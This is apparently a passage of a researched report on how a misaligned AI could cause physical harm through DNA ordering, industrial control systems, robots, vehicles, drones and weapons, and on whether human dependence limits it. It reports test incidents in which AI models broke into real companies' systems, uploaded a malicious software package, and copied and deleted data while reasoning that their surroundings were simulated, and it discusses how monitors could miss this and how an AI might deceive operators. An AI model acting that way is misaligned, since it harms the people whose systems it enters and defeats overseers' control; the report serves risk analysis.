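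One reply is that a supplier can check the customer as well as the sequence. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* points out that an order contains information about both what someone wants and who wants it. Even an unfamiliar sequence comes from a customer with a name, an address and perhaps a research record. A supplier can turn down a customer who has no plausible use for the product, even if the screening software doesn't flag the sequence.

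Lists can also improve. NIST will maintain the federal list and its accompanying algorithm, and NTI wants Congress to authorize tests against AI-designed sequences. Some current proposals also recommend function-based screening, which would try to predict what a sequence does instead of checking whether it resembles a listed one. That would address the criticism directly, but only as far as the predictions are accurate. Teran notes that biological AI models still perform poorly on cases that differ significantly from their training data, and those are the cases a list is most likely to miss.

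The Congressional Research Service adds that an AI-generated design may not work. Somebody has to make and test it to find out, so a designer who needed many attempts would have to place many orders or use a laboratory repeatedly. Each attempt would give a supplier or laboratory another chance to notice what the designer was doing.

The reply about customers is convincing for a stranger with no scientific background, but weaker for a misaligned AI that already works for a respected research group, because the group would pass any identity check and the AI would order under the group's name. The researchers might be the first to notice, when a package arrived that none of them had asked for. The new federal policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models or design tools.

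## Industrial control systems

Computers already control pumps, breakers and furnaces, so an AI that controlled those computers could move water or cut off electricity without hiring anyone or ordering anything. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from the information technology (IT) that a company uses for email and invoices.

### A tank of water

A town might store its drinking water in a tank and want to keep the level around 3 meters. A sensor measures the depth and sends the reading to a controller, which starts a pump if the depth falls below 2.8 meters and stops it if the depth rises above 3.2 meters. The sensor then measures the new level, and the loop repeats. The controller is usually a programmable logic controller, which AFCEA, an association for defense and security professionals, describes as a specialized industrial computer that reads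 sensors and uses the data to control equipment such as breakers and gas valves. An operator watches the level on a screen and can change the two limits or take over the pump.

Suppose the tank's floor covers 50 square meters, the pump delivers 20 liters a second and the town uses 12. With the pump on, the tank gains 8 liters a second and takes about 42 minutes to rise from the lower limit to the upper one. With the pump off, it takes 28 minutes to fall back. The cycle can repeat for weeks without anyone touching the controls.

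The same arithmetic shows how long people have to respond if the controller goes wrong. If the pump didn't stop at 3.2 meters, the water would take another 83 minutes to reach the rim of a 4-meter tank. If the pump didn't start again at 2.8 meters, the town would have about 3.2 hours of water left. A power grid leaves much less time because supply must always match demand, so grid companies rely more on automatic protection than on people noticing a problem.

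### From the office to the pump

An intruder who can read email on a water company's office network can't necessarily start its pumps. In a well-designed plant, the controllers are on a separate network with only a few guarded connections to the office. An intruder who reached the controllers' network would still have to work out what each controller does, which varies from plant to plant.

Dangerous processes also have an independent safety system, with its own sensors and controller, that stops the equipment when a reading leaves the safe range. For the tank, this could be as simple as a float switch near the rim that cuts power to the pump. Some safeguards don't involve a computer, such as an overflow pipe that carries away excess water. If all the electronics fail, an employee can drive to the pump and operate it by hand.

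These barriers aren't always in place. According to the consulting firm Booz Allen, industrial sites relied for decades on "air gaps", meaning no connection between the plant and other networks. But the Internet Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, describes energy companies that are now connecting equipment and adding AI faster than they can set up consistent controls. Safety systems are also computers, and intruders reached the one at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The system shut the plant down, and nobody was harmed.

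The barriers also protect people and machines better than they protect the water supply. A float switch can keep a tank from overflowing, but a town still runs out of water if its pump stops.

### What attacks by people have done

In *Cyber Range for Industrial Control Systems (CR-ICS) for Simulating Attack Scenarios*, a paper from MIT and an Italian security company, Khan, Volpatto and colleagues argue that attacks on industrial control systems should be taken seriously because they can cause physical damage and cascading disruptions in the supply of water, electricity or gas. Publicly documented attacks have mostly caused brief disruptions.

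| Place and date | Physical effect | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran, 2009–2010 (Stuxnet) | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges broke | Not published | Iran replaced them within about a year |
| A German steelworks, reported in 2014 | Severe damage to a furnace | Not published | Not published |
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours | Crews restored power by hand; control centers took months to recover fully |
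| Kyiv, December 2016 | Part of the city lost power | About an hour | Operators switched to manual control |
| Muleshoe, Texas, January 2024 | A water tank overflowed | 30 to 45 minutes | Staff ran the system by hand |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating | Almost two days | The company restored heating |
| Bremanger, Norway, April 2025 | A dam released extra water | Four hours | Staff closed the valve; no damage |
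| Poland, December 2025 | About 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator | Generation continued | Owners had to replace some ruined controllers |

Heavy machinery broke in two of the eight cases. The five disruptions of known duration lasted between half an hour and two days, but repairing the control systems sometimes took much longer than restoring service.

Stuxnet is the best-known case. A U.S. House of Representatives hearing record describes it as malicious software that reportedly destroyed a thousand centrifuges and showed that such attacks are more than an IT problem. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which would mean that two of the world's most capable governments spent years on it. Iran's total output of enriched uranium still rose in 2010, so even the clearest case of lasting damage to machines set the enrichment program back for only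 a fairly short time.

The table doesn't give a success rate for attacks because it includes only those with a known effect. Many intruders have entered industrial networks without changing anything, and companies and governments don't publish every case. At most, the record supports the conclusion that access has rarely led to lasting damage.

The other intruders may also have been able to do more than they did. Booz Allen warns that foreign governments are already inside some American infrastructure networks, mapping them and waiting for the right moment. A government may hold back because it fears retaliation or wants to save its access for a war, but a misaligned AI might have neither reason.

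### Stopping a plant without controlling it

Some of the largest disruptions came from attacks that reached only office computers. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for about five days as a precaution. In September 2025 a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped its factories for about five weeks, far longer than any outage in the table. The factory machines still worked, but the company couldn't run its business without its computers.

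Booz Allen quotes a 146% rise in one year in physical disruptions caused by cyberattacks. That figure appears to come from Waterfall Security, which sells industrial security products, and it counts affected sites, which rose from 412 in 2023 to 1,015 in 2024. There were only 76 separate attacks in 2024, barely more than the year before. A single attack on a large company can stop dozens of sites, so the number of sites can rise this much even if intruders get no better at operating equipment.

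A misaligned AI could halt a factory just by breaking into the company's office network, but the company's managers would decide what stopped and when it restarted, and the AI couldn't use the factory to make anything.

### AI on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks and defense. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial site. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says this doesn't show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the range.

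A month later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports this result and the model's 6 completions in 10 attempts on a simulated corporate network. Both ranges were small and undefended, and AISI gave the model its initial access. Nobody was watching for alarms, and the model was not penalized for triggering them.

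AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes one of them, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both of these OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to solve it.

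Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, not a power plant, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. The test had other limits. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

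Still, the result matters for industrial sites, because the IT part of Cooling Tower stopped Mythos Preview in April. By December, models could get through a much better protected IT network without human help. The office network may therefore not keep a capable AI away from the plant, and the plant's safety would depend more on the barriers behind that network. The published tests don't measure how well those barriers would hold. A simulated plant can include controllers and safety software, but it doesn't include stiff valves or employees who can intervene by hand.

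### AI in attacks on real infrastructure

TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* describes a campaign in Mexico in which an attacker used Claude and GPT-4.1 against targets that included the company that supplies water to the Monterrey area. Hundreds of millions of citizen records were stolen from institutions such as the tax authority. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, to assess the risk to the utility's control systems. There is no public report that the attacker changed anything in the city's water supply.

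The FBI issued a broader warning on December 5, 2026. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that attackers had used AI in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI singled out government and law enforcement. It also listed energy and manufacturing among the many sectors that attackers had targeted since August with ARTEX, an automated hacking tool. The FBI described harm to computer systems and data but no physical effects.

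Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026), a briefing for industrial sites, places the attacks mainly in office networks and at their connections to the internet, from which they could reach the remote-access links into a plant. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still chose the targets and supervised the tools, and the FBI gave no count of incidents. The warning is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and government are happening, but it doesn't show how often they reach a controller.

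Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar assessment in November. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger arose "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Horne was worried that attackers could now find and use old weaknesses on a much larger scale. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using them. Later that month, CyberScoop reported that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it described as faster and cheaper but not novel.

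The NCSC forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). After the Zero Energy result, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), so within a month it had changed its view of what the models can do, though perhaps not its view of past attacks.

These assessments are about people who use AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. That is reasonable for criminals and governments, but a misaligned AI would be a new actor with its own aims, and past human attacks are a poor guide to those aims.

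### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several AI models broke into real organizations that no one had asked them to attack. Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents in September. A testing partner had built exercises in which Claude had to find secret information on a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Four models attacked real systems in seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

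In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed. It found none and managed without the number, though this slowed it down.

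Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a similarly named real company, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real systems because the models believed everything was simulated. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased toward that belief and that they had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

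A model prone to concluding that its surroundings are fake would be especially worrying at an industrial site. Companies train operators on simulated plants whose screens are meant to look like the real ones, so a control room could easily seem to confirm that conclusion.

Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also lists an OpenAI incident and one of AISI's own, in which AISI says agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

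These incidents harmed data, accounts and software, with no publicly reported physical effects. This is only partly reassuring, because the models were looking for secret information and had no reason to operate physical equipment. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. It searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none as severe.

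The incidents show that a model can enter systems without authorization and keep going for many hours. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behavior. But a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated.

### AI that operators install themselves

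An AI wouldn't need to break into a control system if the operator had already given it control. In 2018 Google let an AI system from DeepMind, its research lab, control the cooling at several of its data centers. Every five minutes the AI read thousands of sensors and chose new settings. The local control system checked each setting against limits the operators had chosen, and the operators could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

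That system had only one job. Operators of other plants mostly use AI to advise people, for example by predicting when a machine will need repair or pointing out unusual readings. Bad advice can still do harm if the operator follows it, but someone who knows the plant has a chance to notice the mistake.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in several countries published guidance asking operators to understand the risks of AI before installing it, and to use it in industrial systems only where there is a clear business case. Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* describes the guidance as a cautious baseline that also calls for formal oversight and built-in safety measures. The agencies wrote that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions at industrial sites.

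The guidance isn't binding, and a company under pressure to cut costs might give an AI more control than the agencies would like. The U.S. Department of Energy's Stormbreaker tool makes a scenario harder until the model fails, so a utility can find out what an AI can do for an attacker or a defender. Its Mjölnir AI Testbed compares how easily attackers can manipulate different models or get them to leak information. The department expects the results to help utilities decide where they can safely use AI. But a model that passes a test may still misbehave in the plant. Anthropic's own pre-release tests, for example, hadn't revealed the problems behind the September assessment.

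### Defenses that work against any attacker

Securing the connections to an industrial control system stops an AI as well as it stops a criminal. Monitum OT advises industrial sites to separate the plant's network from the office network and to require more than a password for every remote connection. AISI recommends basics such as regular updates, strict access controls, and thorough logs.

The NCSC now wants organizations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An office can restart its laptops overnight, but a water company can't always stop a pump to update its controller, and some controllers are decades old. For industrial sites like this, reducing the number of connections is probably more realistic than keeping up with every update.

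Money is a problem too. The United States has around 150,000 public water systems, many with only a few employees. Woollacott (2026) reports in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that British infrastructure operators need to invest much more and make better use of the help already available.

Software cannot override the older physical defenses. A relief valve opens at its set pressure however skilled the attacker is, and an overflow pipe needs no software updates. Engineers can add such limits wherever a wrong command could hurt somebody, although the limits do little to keep the service running.

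To keep industrial equipment running when its controllers fail, a company needs spare controllers, clean copies of their programs and people who can operate the equipment by hand. Ukrainian crews restored power in 2015 by driving to the substations and closing the breakers manually. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they still knew how to use them. A company that automates further, with or without AI, may keep the manual controls but lose the people who have practiced using them.

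## Robots, vehicles and weapons

Most industrial robots are mechanical arms that stay in one spot in a factory and repeat a program an engineer wrote. Controlling one would give an AI about as much freedom as controlling a pump, because the arm can weld or lift only what somebody puts in front of it. Vehicles, drones and humanoids are more like a body because they can go to where the work is. But they need charging and repairs, and many also need a person connected remotely.

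### How many machines there are

The factory and service robot figures below are from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), an industry body that publishes the standard counts. The humanoid range is from the market research firms Omdia and IDC, and the other numbers are from companies and governments. Some figures are for machines in use and others are for a year's sales, so they are only roughly comparable.

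| Kind of machine | What usually controls it | Newest count |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | A fixed program | 5 million in factories in 2025 |
| Professional service robots, such as warehouse carts | Onboard software | Almost 250,000 sold in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis | Onboard software, with remote human help | About 3,000 at Waymo alone in early 2026 |
| Drones | A pilot, or software that follows a route | More than 800,000 on the US register in 2025; Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million that year |
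| Humanoids | Onboard software or a remote operator | Roughly 13,000 to 18,000 sold in 2025 |
| Surgical robots | A surgeon at a console | More than 10,000 of the da Vinci model in hospitals in 2025 |

Factory robots are numerous but not very flexible. China has around 2 million of them, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), but a welding arm can't leave its cell, and changing its job usually takes an engineer. Humanoids could in principle do the widest range of work, but in 2025 factories installed more than 30 industrial robots for every humanoid sold. Drones are plentiful and can go almost anywhere, but a small one carries little and usually has to land within an hour.

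These kinds overlap, because a person with a headset can also control a humanoid robot from another room. Many robots learn this way. A person guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model trains on the recordings, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

Chinese factories build many of the robots that American AI models could control, but politics may affect the supply of robots in the United States. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, citing Axios, reports that the US government has taken steps to stop new sales of Chinese-made robots, which it considers a security risk.

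### From an instruction to a moving hand

Suppose a worker tells a humanoid robot to fill a tray with metal brackets. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* describes a design that uses two models for this. A reasoning model uses the camera images to break the request into steps, such as picking up the nearest bracket. A vision-language-action model then uses each step and the camera images to generate movements of the arms and fingers. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) explains that such models treat movement like text, predicting the next motion much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

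Ordinary control software runs below both models. It compares each joint's angle with the angle the model specified and adjusts the motor, typically hundreds of times a second. Meanwhile, the reasoning model checks whether the bracket has landed in the tray. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a version that processes raw video instead of still images, so it can detect a failure as it happens.

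A general-purpose language model can also do the planning or write the code that moves the robot. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that already handled the body's movements. Newer models are much better at this. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm and brushes to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with very good results after five attempts.

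*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, notes that models running in distant data centers are slow between commands, because they take time to generate each command and the internet adds a delay. A robot walking at one meter a second would travel three meters while waiting three seconds for a new instruction. Balance and collision avoidance therefore have to run on the robot or close to it. A data-center AI would be directing local software, and if the connection failed, that software would control what the robot did next.

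Robots need touch less than some roboticists expected. One roboticist, who spoke to Scientific American, had designed tasks that he thought would require a robot to feel force, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Robots from the startup Physical Intelligence did them using only cameras, after training on more video demonstrations. Soft objects such as cloth are still difficult for many systems, perhaps because cloth changes shape every time a hand moves it.

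Reliability is harder to fix with one good demonstration. A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time has only a 44% chance of finishing twenty steps without a mistake. It can often notice a mistake and try again, but some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone.

### Piano, chess and laundry

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks came from homes and light industry. For each task, a model got five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

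GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 episodes, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

The models did badly at some ordinary housework, which is harder for a language model than finding a checkmate in one move. Across 90 episodes, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

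The test doesn't show how the models would do with a real robot. Perlo and colleagues describe the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to work as intended in the physical world. Simulated hardware also doesn't wear out or injure anyone. The tasks were short and began in prepared scenes, so the score gives little idea of whether a model could keep a robot useful for a week.

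Results on real machines are lower but rising quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes tests in which XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, had models control a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot, and it spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts.

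*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, finds the same trend across several benchmarks. The odds that the best system beats π0, an older reference model, rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. However, Playground says that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

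Playground forecasts that, if the recent pace continues, the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but the forecast is a reason not to assume that today's failures with dishes and laundry will last. It also bears directly on Cotra and Lee's disagreement about humanoids.

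### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a vision-language-action model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable. The company had already tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids there moved loose metal brackets into designated containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

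That is a real factory job, and the result is much better than the models achieved with simulated dishes, but it was a proof of concept on one task. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google didn't disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was moving. A 96% success rate could mean 24 out of 25 attempts or 960 out of 1,000, and 25 attempts would be little evidence of how the robots would perform over a full shift.

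Even if the rate held up, a robot that handled 500 brackets in a shift would get 20 wrong. Someone would have to find and correct those mistakes, or they would affect later steps on the line. The trial also does not show that the robots could charge, repair or restock themselves.

Performance also varied widely in the laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model had scored zero on the lid and dustpan tasks, so progress was fast but from a low start. Zhu and Cai reviewed the research up to August 2026 and concluded that it had shown robotics to be feasible within limits, but hadn't shown that robots could work reliably unattended in the open world.

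### Waymo's cars and the people behind them

Driverless taxis are the best example of robots already working in public in large numbers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

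A Waymo car's onboard computers do the driving, so it doesn't need a data center for every maneuver. In unclear situations, the car can send a request to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path but doesn't drive the car. In early 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 of these workers were on duty at a time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. That is enough as long as the cars don't all need help at once.

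In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker for confirmation, and the sudden rush of requests caused delays. Many cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion until Waymo suspended the service.

The cars also depend on people at depots to charge, clean and repair them. Even a small physical problem can strand a car. Waymo's Jaguars, for example, can't close their own doors and can't drive away if a passenger leaves one open. In Atlanta, Waymo has paid DoorDash couriers to shut the doors.

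Regulators and the company can also take the cars off some or all roads. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

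An AI that took control of these cars could move people and some cargo, but it would still need people or robots to load boxes and plug in chargers. Without the depots, the fleet would run out of charge, probably within a day or so. None of the 2026 pauses tested whether Waymo could stop cars whose software overrode its instructions, because the company's system was working normally and followed the instruction to stay off freeways.

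### Who can stop a fleet

A manufacturer can often change thousands of machines at once by sending them new software, though updates reach only machines that go online and accept them. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over its driver-assistance system and delivered the fix mainly as an over-the-air update. A manufacturer can loosen limits this way as easily as it can tighten them. The drone maker DJI long used software to keep its drones out of restricted airspace, but in January 2025 it replaced most of those blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

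The company that runs the robots can stop them more directly by closing the account that assigns their work. If a robot's planner is a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI can also cut off access to the model. The robot's local software might still hold it upright or return it to its charger, but the robot would get no new plans. This wouldn't work against an AI running on servers that neither company controls.

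Factory robots usually have a red emergency button that cuts power to the motors, and many work behind a fence whose gate stops them when opened. A button wired directly to the power supply doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. But somebody has to be near enough to press it, and cutting power isn't always safe. A humanoid that loses power may fall on the person beside it, and a drone will fall out of the sky. Zhu and Cai warn that an available takeover button doesn't prove anyone has effective control, since a person also has to notice the problem and react in time.

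Product-safety law works more slowly, but it can take a whole fleet off the road. California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a Waymo competitor, in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and its owner, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business the following year. The US road safety agency can also order a recall of vehicles with a safety defect.

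Most countries have no equally powerful regulator for robots that don't drive on roads. Perlo and colleagues argue that rules written for industrial robots don't suit highly autonomous machines that keep learning, because a safety test only assesses the machine as it was on the day of the test. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers robots, but Perlo and colleagues found its overlap with the AI Act confusing. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules about who is liable.

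Security researchers have reported flaws in commercial robots, some of which could let an outsider take control. A manufacturer's or operator's remote stop might therefore fail if an AI got into the system first. People can also sometimes persuade the language models that run some robots to break their safety rules. Google tested for this with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones, and 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for an earlier robotics model. This result is encouraging about misuse by people, but the test didn't cover a model with harmful aims of its own.

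### Weapons that governments connect

A weapon is also an actuator, but an AI can't simply order one online as it can a courier. Armed forces own and guard the most powerful weapons and decide which software may control them. Those decisions determine much of what a misaligned AI could do with military force.

The term "autonomous weapon" usually means a weapon that can select and attack a target without further action by a person. Many systems need more human involvement than that. In Ukraine, for example, some drones fly the last few hundred meters by themselves after a pilot chooses the target, because jamming often breaks the radio link. Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat.

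Jamming would also cut off an AI that was steering drones from a data center. Putting more of the decisions on board lets military drones keep working when they are jammed, but it removes a point at which a person could call off an attack. Soldiers still have to carry, arm and launch most drones, so an AI would usually need their cooperation or need to deceive them with a false order.

The Pentagon is expanding its use of these systems and setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. An internal memo of November 30, 2026 sets a target for the command to start work by October 1, 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A common command could make it easier to test and recall drones. It might also lead to more weapons sharing the same software, so a single fault or intrusion would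 reach more of them.

The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander could satisfy it by deciding when and where to release a weapon and what kind of target it may attack, then leaving the software to select and attack individual targets.

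No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

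Rules of this kind could affect a misaligned AI only indirectly, by changing what governments build and connect. If the rules required a person to confirm each target, an AI would have to deceive or replace that person. The rules would not affect weapons held by governments that refused to sign.

### Nuclear launch

Nuclear-armed governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over drones. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either of these joint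 statements.

These are political promises, and outsiders cannot inspect the systems behind them. They also allow AI in other parts of nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders make decisions but must never make those decisions for them. In practice, helping with a decision and making it can be hard to separate, since a president might have only minutes to decide and would rely on information from the warning systems.

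In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that didn't exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because he didn't fully trust the new system. A misaligned AI in a warning system would have no authority to launch anything, but it could send a false report to someone who does. An officer who had relied on its warnings for years might be less suspicious than Petrov.

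## Whether dependence on people and machines limits a misaligned AI

Almost everything a data-center AI could use to act on the world has people around it, who load it, guard it, repair it or pay for it. Many people find this reassuring. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To do physical harm, a misaligned AI needs actuators that it does not control.
2. The people behind those actuators would notice what was going on, or would refuse to take part.
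3. Without those people the AI could not act, and before long its own hardware would stop.
4. So a misaligned AI cannot do lasting harm on a large scale.

Each of the three premises is true in some cases, but the conclusion follows only if all three are true of the same harm at the same time. "Lasting harm on a large scale" also covers very different things. An AI that wrecked one town's water supply and lost power the next morning would have failed, consistent with the argument, but it would still have left the town without water.

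### Actuators that the AI does not control

Today, companies and governments own the trucks, laboratories, breakers and weapons that a misaligned AI would depend on, and people operate or supervise most of them. But an AI can use an actuator without controlling it. The assistant that bought a shipping label in Denver got a parcel delivered to Austin without any control over the Postal Service.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, answer the objection that "AI has no body" by arguing that a robot body is just one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, organizations and human operators. They caution that although experiments have shown that language models can use particular tools under test conditions, this doesn't establish that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure.

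Operators also give AI systems control on purpose, so whether the premise holds depends on the deployment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control: how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach (such as the internet or cloud servers), and what it has permission to do (such as making payments). A customer service chatbot scores low on all three, but the same model might score high if its owner connected it to a company's cloud account.

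### Whether people would notice or refuse

People can refuse to take part only if they know enough to object, and most people in a long chain don't. Postal workers, for example, have no reason to wonder who bought a label. People who do know enough may take part anyway, as the London arsonists did.

A plan is more likely to be reported if it needs more people who know that something is wrong. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With ten such people, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90%. With a hundred it is 37%, and with a thousand it is about 1 in 23,000.

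Real people don't decide independently whether to report something, since colleagues can talk each other into it or out of it. Someone who suspects nothing will almost never report anything. The calculation is therefore reassuring about large conspiracies of informed people, but it doesn't apply to a large number of ordinary-looking errands.

Everyone may notice an attack without knowing who is behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Knowing who was responsible emerged as a key need, because it would shape the international response. Officials who blamed a foreign government would be searching for the wrong attacker.

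### Whether losing people would disable the AI

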